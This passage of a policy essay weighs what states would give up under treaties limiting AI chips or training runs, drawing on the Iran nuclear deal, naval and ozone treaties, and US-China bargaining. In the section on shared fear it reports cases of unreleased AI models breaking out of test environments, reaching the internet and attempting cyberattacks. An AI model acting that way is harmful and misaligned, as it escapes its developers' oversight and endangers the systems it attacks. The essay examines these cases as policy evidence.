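The nuclear deal required Iran to dilute its surplus enriched uranium or exchange it abroad for natural uranium. In December 2015 a ship took about 11 tonnes of the enriched uranium to Russia. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* notes that Iran met the cap on enriched uranium partly through exemptions for material in nuclear waste and laboratory contamination, and that the deal did not limit Iran's stock of natural uranium.

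In return, Iran received sanctions relief in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that it had taken the first steps. The European Union ended its bans on Iranian oil, banking and shipping, and the United States stopped applying many of its sanctions. Iran's oil exports recovered, but many foreign banks stayed away for fear of the remaining American sanctions.

### The payment stops

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. TRT World's *US faces test over balancing Iran diplomacy and Israel policy* attributes the withdrawal to the change of administration. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

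The deal gave Iran little protection against the return of sanctions. The American government had promised not to reimpose them, but only as far as the separate powers of the president and Congress allowed. If sanctions returned, Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises.

Iran waited about a year while European governments tried to preserve some of the trade, then broke the limits one at a time. It exceeded the stock cap and the 3.67 per cent ceiling in July 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In 2021 it reached 60 per cent enrichment. That year, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it also responded to the American withdrawal by suspending an agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

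The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). The stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly 36 times as much as the cap had allowed and enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

### From renewed talks to war

The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks in April and May 2025. Israel attacked Iran two days before the sixth round, and American aircraft bombed Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz nine days after Israel's attack, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks* (2025).

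UN sanctions returned that September through a procedure called snapback. If one party complained that another was seriously breaking the deal, the Security Council had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution did not pass within 30 days, the old sanctions came back. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

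Britain, France and Germany started this procedure in August, less than two months before it was due to expire. Iran signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA in September but formally cancelled it in November, after the agency's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and immediately let it sell oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The memorandum gave them 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) reports that both sides broke the ceasefire, the deadline passed on 17 August without a deal, and Trump announced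 a campaign of "Economic Warfare". He also said an American naval blockade was still in force.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says Russia and China are unlikely to support new penalties. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 bombing began. No agreed cap is in operation, and nobody outside Iran can verify how much enriched uranium it has.

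### How can a state trust future payments?

A government can cancel oil shipments or restore sanctions within weeks, but a country that has destroyed its factories may need years to rebuild them. Suppose a country gives up a programme worth 10 a year to it in return for 12 a year. If the other government stops before the first yearly payment, the country has lost the programme and received nothing for it.

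| | Equipment destroyed | Equipment stored | Equipment destroyed after an advance of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years needed to restart | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Value lost while restarting | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| Advance already received | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Net loss | 40 | 5 | 10 |

The owner gains only 2 a year while the deal lasts, so without an advance it would need 20 years of payments to recover a loss of 40. It would be reluctant to destroy anything unless it trusted the payer's future governments as well as the present one.

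Storage solves this problem for the owner, but if the owner restarts, the payer has only half a year to respond. North Korea and Iran both kept much of their capacity this way. North Korea's small reactor was running again about three months after the decision to stop the oil shipments. Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and could use some as spare parts. It gave up more at its Arak reactor, where it had to remove the core vessel and fill the vessel's openings with concrete.

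Dividing the deal into stages limits what either side can lose at once. If the owner in the example destroyed a quarter of its equipment at a time and was paid for each quarter before starting the next, it would lose at most 10 if the other side defaulted after the first. Iran's deal began this way, and Iran received sanctions relief only after inspectors had verified its first cuts. But each stage also gives both sides another chance to stop. North Korea had to satisfy the inspectors before it received the most important reactor parts, and because of years of delay, the deal collapsed before either side reached that step.

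Another solution is to compensate states with something that cannot easily be taken back, such as the $200,000 advances for seal skins or the natural uranium Iran received for its surplus. The Multilateral Fund's grants bought equipment that factories could keep. The ban on Pacific bases gave Japan an advantage that its rivals could remove only through years of visible construction.

The seal convention also gave the United States a commercial reason to keep sharing sealskins with Canada and Japan. If it had stopped, it could have kept all the Pribilof skins instead of 70 per cent, but Canadian and Japanese crews would have been free to hunt at sea again. The United States would have lost money if that hunting reduced its harvest by more than 30 per cent. The threat was credible because hunting at sea had already helped destroy most of the herd once.

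The nuclear deals gave the United States a lower risk that another country would build a bomb, but no similar income. American governments disagreed about how much that lower risk was worth. Trump considered the limits on Iran too weak and too short-lived to justify the sanctions relief, even though Iran was complying with them.

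## What would a limit on AI chips require states to give up?

What states would give up depends on what the treaty limits. A cap on the number of AI chips would mainly cost chip makers and cloud companies, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would let owners keep earning money from existing chips but stop AI companies from building better models. The main draft treaties focus on training and would let states keep most of their chips under supervision. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so any fixed limit would cost more each year as long as demand kept growing.

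### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think it would plausibly lead to human extinction. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join. The treaty's limits would stay until it was safe to develop more capable AI, which might take decades.

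The main limit applies to training, the process by which a developer creates or improves a model by adjusting its internal settings. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
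| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a standard unit of computing power, could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴, the banned level, in two years. At the same rate per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach that level in less than three hours. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the permitted amount. Companies could keep running these models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

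The rules for existing chips cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments would have to find all such clusters and gather them into monitored facilities. They would also have to give the coalition a register of the chips' types, quantities and locations, and update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not check, which might leave some data centres unused.

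Under this plan, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The coalition's leaders could also cap yearly production at a level that allowed for replacements and "modest expansion". The plan therefore allows a production freeze but does not require one, and its rules on chips do not limit how many a state may hold.

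The draft also bans some research, including work on better training methods and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would need 27 times as much computation today. Without the research ban, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit for it to stay as strict.

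They admit that the treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in AI and that inspections might expose secrets. They also say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept the treaty.

### An earlier cap and a later exit plan

Two years earlier, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had proposed the same ban above 10²⁴ operations in a draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Developers would have to follow safety rules above 10²¹, a tenth of the level at which the later plan requires approval. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban, and Miotti and Wasil expect the thresholds to fall as training methods improve. Governments would themselves report large concentrations of advanced chips, and would later negotiate over an agency to check the reports.

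The two drafts differ most in how they treat existing models. The 2023 text bans the "possession and use" of systems above the threshold, as well as their development. Read literally, it would now shut down dozens of models that companies run every day. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier policy paper, said that a compute cap would leave the vast majority of AI innovation unimpeded. That claim was easier to defend when few models were near the limit.

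A state also needs to know how long its sacrifice will last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty because it had achieved its aim. The paper recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax it. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

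Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider catching up could leave in time to stay ahead. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, but battleships took years to build, so a navy could safely wait longer.

An end date makes a limit cheaper for companies because they can treat part of the loss as a delay. But Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand. Governments might then have to tighten the limit to get the same effect.

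### Four things a treaty could limit

The proposals combine several limits with different costs. A treaty could limit the chips a state holds, the chips its factories make, the size of training runs or the uses it permits.

| Limit on | Closest past example | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | The Washington treaty's caps on battleship tonnage | Growth in AI compute, and chip sales beyond replacements |
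| Chips made | The Montreal Protocol's freeze of 1989 | Growth in chip sales |
| Size of training runs | The Washington treaty's 35,000-ton limit on each new battleship | Better AI models |
| Permitted uses | The centrifuges Iran could keep at Fordow but not use on uranium | Banned uses, and some secrecy about permitted ones |

A stock cap would hurt chip makers most. They could sell replacements, but few owners would need any at first. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. British shipyards had the same problem in the 1920s, when most of the navy's larger battleships were too new to replace.

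A production freeze would require states to give up less than a stock freeze, because chip makers would keep their current sales and lose only the growth. It would also do less to restrain AI, because the stock of chips could keep growing. If factories made 20 million chips a year, for example, and each chip lasted five years, the stock would grow until it reached 100 million.

How much a limit would require states to give up depends partly on what it measures. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Under a cap on raw power, companies could still run more agents by replacing old chips with ones better suited to the task, so they would give up less than the figures for raw power suggest.

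A limit on training runs leaves states free to own and make chips. Cloud companies could still rent out chips to run existing models, and companies that develop new models would lose the most. Scher and colleagues compare this limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They also cite the Washington treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. That comparison is loose, because the naval powers had to destroy their surplus battleships, while AI companies could keep their oversized models.

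The Washington treaty is also their model for the chip register, since its members gave one another inventories of their battleships. But the treaty listed only 70 ships that members could keep, whereas a chip register would have to cover millions of processors.

For limits on use, the paper cites as a precedent the inspections that let countries without nuclear weapons run nuclear reactors. Such limits preserve most of the income from chips but require close monitoring. Military and intelligence agencies own data centres too, so the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The paper acknowledges that other members might find this unfair.

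The Montreal Protocol has been cited as a precedent for binding private companies, because the United States amended its Clean Air Act to implement it.

### How much money is at stake?

Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, do much of the spending on AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of company results and forecasts, puts their combined capital investment at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

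| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Total | 720–740 |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI. The total equals more than 2 per cent of American economic output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year. The spending contributes less than that to American growth, because part of it pays for imported equipment and for data centres abroad.

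The earnings of chip makers such as Nvidia are easier to see than those of AI services. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the autumn results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. But Chang notes that investors are still watching for returns on the companies' spending. Much of what a freeze would take from the cloud companies is therefore income they expect but do not yet have.

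This makes V in the acceptance condition hard to estimate. A freeze would be very expensive if AI services eventually earn far more than the data centres cost, but otherwise it would save the companies from a bad investment, much as the Washington treaty saved governments from a battleship race. Buyers seem to expect AI services to earn that much. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply, and Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

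### How fast is the stock growing, and who has it?

The world's AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). Sales growth has slowed since a surge in 2023, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has still grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

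The current total is less certain. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At the usual growth rate, it would have reached about 27 million by July. But *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 60 very large sites had the capacity of 12 million H100s in July, or 27 per cent of the world total. That implies a total of about 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, which may explain part of the difference.

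A treaty that froze the stock would need a much better count than this. If the parties disagreed about whether the starting total was 27 million or 44 million, they would also disagree about how much each could keep.

The United States has acquired 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). In the first half of 2026 its share rose to 78 per cent. China has about 10 per cent, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch AI bases the estimates mainly on customs records, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

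China has 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because of export controls and its reliance on weaker chips. A cap on the number of chips would therefore suit the United States, whose chips are more powerful on average. China would probably prefer a cap on total computing power, which would let it own more chips.

### Why a fixed cap costs more each year

How much a state gives up under a cap depends on what it would have had without the cap, so the loss grows as demand grows. In the invented example below, a country has 100 units of AI compute when it signs a treaty that freezes its stock. Without the treaty, it would have doubled its stock every year.

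| Years after signing | Units without a treaty | Units given up | Income lost that year if a unit always earns $1 billion | Income lost that year if earnings per unit fall 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | $300 billion | $108 billion |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | $700 billion | $151 billion |

The last column is more realistic, because companies would use the first units for their most valuable work and each extra unit would earn less. Even so, the yearly loss more than doubles between the first year and the third. If demand stopped growing after the first year, the loss would stop growing too.

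Past freezes limited things that were growing more slowly than AI compute. When the Montreal parties agreed to limit HFCs, use of these gases was on course to double in five to seven years. AI compute has been doubling about every seven months. A government might accept a freeze in its first year but find it intolerable by the third, even if the only change was that the market it was giving up had grown.

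Governments could slow the rise in cost by raising the cap on a schedule. Finke expects gradual increases as risks come under control, and the yearly production limit that Scher and colleagues suggest allows some growth. Each increase would also weaken the restraint the treaty was meant to provide.

### Who would bear the cost?

Chip makers would lose most from a cap on chips, and they are concentrated in a few places. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need.

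Taiwan's loss could be large relative to its economy, yet Taiwan might have no vote on the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections. They also propose banning the design of better AI chips, so manufacturers could not sell customers faster chips to replace working ones.

Cloud companies would lose growth but save the money they would have spent on more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Under a stock cap, cloud companies could charge more for the use of the chips they already had.

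The companies that rent computing power from cloud companies would pay those higher prices. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It also reports that both have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. A limit on training would hurt them even more, because they compete by releasing better models. It would affect cloud companies less, because the top AI developers don't use much of the world's AI compute.

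Governments might owe some of these companies compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the United States could use its constitutional power to seize private property to take the chips, but it would have to pay for them. That payment would not cover the growth the owners had expected, a gap that British armour makers also faced after 1922.

Users would forgo cheaper and better services. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure. Most users therefore live in countries that would have little influence over the terms. Under the 2025 plan, they would keep today's models but have to wait for any medical or scientific advances that depended on more capable general-purpose models.

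States that hope to catch up in AI compute would have to give up or at least postpone that chance. A stock cap based on current shares would allow the United States about seven times as much AI compute as China. In 1922, Japan objected to a naval treaty ratio that gave the United States less than twice Japan's tonnage.

China's loss from a treaty depends on whether it would have caught up without one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). If the gap would otherwise have widened, a freeze would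 cost China less than the size of the gap suggests. If Chinese leaders expect their chip industry to succeed in the 2030s, they will see the cost as much higher.

A limit on training would divide the loss differently. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a common ceiling, American companies could not extend that lead by training larger models, while others could still train up to the ceiling. The United States would therefore give up more than China. Countries with few chips of their own would lose less at first, but under the 2025 plan they could not buy the equipment to start their own AI chip industry without consent from the United States and China, which would be their two strongest competitors.

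## Does AI compute share the features that made earlier freezes acceptable?

AI compute shares some of the features that made earlier freezes acceptable, but mostly in a weaker form. Better software would reduce the economic harm of a chip limit, but it would also restore much of the danger the limit was meant to reduce. The United States has things to offer China in return for restraint, though China is trying to do without some of them. Leaders of several AI companies want a slower pace, but neither government has accepted one. The two countries' unequal positions may be the hardest problem, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres but would struggle to trace smuggled chips and rented computing power. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of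 incidents, but they had not limited chips.

### Substitutes that bring back the danger

A refrigerator with a replacement gas keeps food cold without harming the ozone layer. Under a chip limit, a better training method lets a company build the same AI model with fewer chips, but it also brings back any danger from the model.

In the invented example below, a country loses 100 by accepting a limit and gains 80 from the other country's restraint. A substitute then lets both countries recover 60 per cent of what they gave up.

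| | No substitute | Harmless substitute | Substitute with the same danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' restraint (R) | 80 | 80 | 32 |
| Recovered by substitutes (S) | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total gain | 80 | 140 | 92 |
| Value given up (V) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Does signing pay? | No | Yes | No |

The harmless substitute turns the treaty from a net loss into a net gain. The dangerous substitute cuts the net loss from 20 to 8 but can never produce a gain, because it reduces the treaty's benefit in the same proportion as its cost. If countries recovered everything, both would fall to zero.

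Software also improves quickly. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a frozen stock of chips could do the work of three times as many chips after one year and nine times as many after two. The United States and the Soviet Union got around the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by putting multiple warheads on each missile, but that was much slower.

Running a finished model is also starting to take less computation. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, uses a method that greatly reduces the computation needed for long texts. Phones and laptops could also handle some everyday tasks on their own processors, and a limit that applied only to large clusters would not cover that use.

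Some substitutes do resemble the replacements for CFCs. A hospital might get most of what it wants from a system that only reads scans, and a company might manage with an existing model. The 2025 draft treaty would allow both, so users would lose less than one might expect from the chip figures. These substitutes are much less useful to a company or army that wants the most capable general-purpose model, and such buyers have the strongest reason to resist a limit.

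Negotiators can also close gaps in a treaty later, as the naval powers did with cruisers in 1930. But a cruiser takes years to build in a visible shipyard, while a researcher can test a better training method on a small number of chips and email it abroad. A ban on such research would be much harder to check than a limit on chips.

### What could the United States offer?

The United States could compensate China with chips, access to AI services or relief from trade controls. It has already exchanged some access to chips for money. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China if 15 per cent of the revenue went to the US Treasury (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December the administration also approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip, the H200.

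The exchange brought in revenue but no Chinese promise to limit AI. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return and that China did not want the chips. Later events partly support this. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there were few orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

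A cap on chips would also make chips less useful as compensation. Imported processors would count towards China's total, so they would be valuable only if China had room under its cap or could use them to replace weaker ones. China might still accept them if the cap limited the number of chips, since each H200 would count as only one chip regardless of its performance.

Access to AI services avoids that problem, because American companies could keep the chips and rent out their use. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, includes a scenario in which Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. Washington could monitor such access and cut it off quickly. Relying on it would be a serious weakness for China, much like North Korea's dependence on fuel oil that its suppliers could stop shipping.

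Trade relief may be the most valuable offer because it could cover far more than chips. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi extended a trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two governments are therefore already bargaining over trade, but China did not promise to limit AI in return.

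American politics makes each kind of payment difficult. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, argues that export controls exist to protect strategic advantages even when that reduces sales, and that a country can't claim to be winning a race while handing its competitor the tools to catch up. The think tank American Compass wants to ban sales of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to Chinese companies. Donors to the Multilateral Fund faced no comparable objection because a modern refrigerator factory in India did not threaten them.

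Other countries might be easier to compensate for accepting limits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended giving partners such as India, Israel and Poland better access to American chips, and using chips as leverage. Many smaller states have no chip industry to protect and little prospect of building one, so guaranteed access to AI services could be worth more to them than the right to own more chips. A treaty would probably still fail without China, however many other countries joined.

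### The case for a threat

Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on 6 October 2026, proposes using pressure as well as reward. It followed calls by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for slower development of the most advanced AI, an idea known as *pacing*. Goldstein and Salib argue that the deal has to be mutual because China will refuse one that puts it permanently in second place. They also argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

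They had long favoured cooperation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models in January 2025, their article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) argued that collaboration was the rational American response. The newer article discusses how to get China to agree.

A threat lowers V in the acceptance condition by making China's position without a treaty worse. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members similarly worsened the position of countries that considered staying out.

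Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of how much pressure chip controls could apply. They compare the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

| American controls | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | US lead in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rented access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
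| Strictly enforced | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A treaty that froze today's shares would keep the American lead at about sevenfold. If Chinese leaders expected their chip industry to struggle, they might prefer that to a 17-fold lead under strict controls. If they expected it to succeed, they could refuse the treaty and face a fivefold lead by 2030, even under strict controls. The threat of strict controls is therefore weakest against a government that trusts its own chip industry. China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that its government does, or at least wants Washington to think so.

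Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. The political scientist Michael McFaul estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American firms more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade (*How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Separating the semiconductor industries alone would damage companies in friendly places, especially Taiwan. A threat that works costs much less, and Washington could limit it to chips and cloud services. But the more the threat would cost to carry out, the less likely China is to believe it.

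China can also retaliate. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. A year later, American officials were still trying to get shipments back to normal. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others in the technology industry make a different objection. They argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant sooner, so throttling would use up American leverage. Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake, but China's efforts to replace American chips are consistent with the argument.

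Pressure could also confirm Chinese suspicions about the purpose of a deal. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the idea that governments should control AI by restricting hardware, and partly to the choice of China as the main target. Chinese officials may well see a chip treaty as a continuation of that policy.

A threat works as a bargaining tool only if it is conditional. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad. It asked for no AI limits in exchange. Washington could still offer to relax the new rule, but if Beijing expects controls whatever it does, it has no reason to sign a treaty to avoid them. Anthropic and many American security hawks want strict controls anyway, because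 they think the United States can safely slow down only if China is slowing too.

### How strong is the shared fear?

Governments limited nuclear missiles after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. They had less evidence when they signed the Montreal Protocol, but scientists knew how certain chemicals could destroy ozone and had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The evidence about AI consists mainly of incidents and arguments about where they might lead.

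Goldstein and Salib describe several cases where powerful unreleased models broke out of closed test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Anton Leicht adds that safety measures keep failing, and that researchers increasingly find AI helping them build better AI (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). The incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably contain their current models, but weaker evidence that a future model would escape human control altogether and cause a catastrophe.

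The evidence of harm from AI most resembles ozone science between 1974 and 1985, when researchers had a plausible theory of harm but had not yet found the ozone hole. American officials later had estimates of skin cancer deaths to compare with the cost of controls. No estimate of the harm from AI is as widely accepted, so it is hard to use numbers to persuade a government that doubts the danger.

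AI company leaders are more worried than DuPont's were at a similar stage. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Commercial interest explains their position less well than it explained DuPont's, because AI companies don't expect to have a harmless substitute for their most advanced products. However, a slowdown that bound everyone would also protect whoever was ahead.

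The companies could not do this alone. Leicht thinks they would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, in terms of either the models' abilities or their use of computing power. They would then need a way to check one another and a government willing to bind any company that refused. Some people argue that the president could use competition law to stop them from coordinating. The Center for American Progress warned before the September summit that key groups might ignore the idea until Washington or Beijing treated it as at least possible.

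Neither government did so that month. Trump indicated he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, attributes China's reaction partly to fierce opposition to American containment. He thinks it may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Both governments acknowledge some danger. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reported that Bessent had already named two main risks, the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

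The same fear can also be a reason to race. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used for cyberattacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and points out that at most one side can win, that the winner might not be the United States, and that the race could end with humanity losing control of AI.

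Rival governments fully share only that last danger. A government that fears losing to a rival will want the rival to stop but will be tempted to continue itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and that a control regime including China could prevent one through safety standards, verification and limits on compute. It distinguishes this race from the pursuit of general technological advantage, which a country could continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Both arguments depend on leaders believing that the winner would be in danger too.

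Many people reject that belief. Rhodium Group reports that Huang and other influential technology figures regard *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, as one more step in normal development. If they are right, a freeze would give up a great deal of income to avert a danger that ordinary engineering could handle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, objects on political grounds, rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology.

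Public concern about AI is real but not focused on catastrophe. An American survey of April 2023 was titled *AI Doomsday Worries many Americans. So does Apocalypse from Climate Change, Nukes, War, and More*. In the November 2026 elections, much of the anger at the industry was about new data centres and the lobbying power of large technology companies. Voters with those complaints might welcome a limit on chips even if they don't fear superintelligence, just as taxpayers welcomed the limit on battleships.

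### Equal or unequal caps?

Suppose the United States has 72 units of AI compute and China has 10, in line with their shares of the compute added worldwide since 2022. The table compares four possible caps.

| Type of cap | US limit | Chinese limit | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 72 | 10 | Stops growing | Stops growing |
| Equal, at the Chinese level | 10 | 10 | Gives up 86% of its stock | Stops growing |
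| Equal, at the American level | 72 | 72 | Stops growing | Can grow sevenfold |
| 5:3 ratio, at the American level | 72 | 43 | Stops growing | Can grow fourfold |

A freeze at present levels would give China a far worse ratio than the one Japan's officers resented. Setting equal limits at China's level would require the United States to switch off most of its data centres, while setting them at the American level would leave China unrestrained for years. If China's stock doubled every year, it would take almost three years to reach the American level of 72 units, and until then the United States would bear the economic cost of a freeze that bound only itself.

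In 1972 the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it had more bombers and better technology. The American lead in chips comes with a lead in AI models, so China has fewer advantages to offset it. Brookings credits China with the lead in physical AI, such as robots, which a treaty could leave unlimited. Chinese models have also come closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. Both might make a lower cap easier for China to accept, but they would also make American officials less confident that a large lead in chips would keep the United States safe.

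China's view of the Cold War is another obstacle. Mark Beall, who wrote the Townhall column, reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

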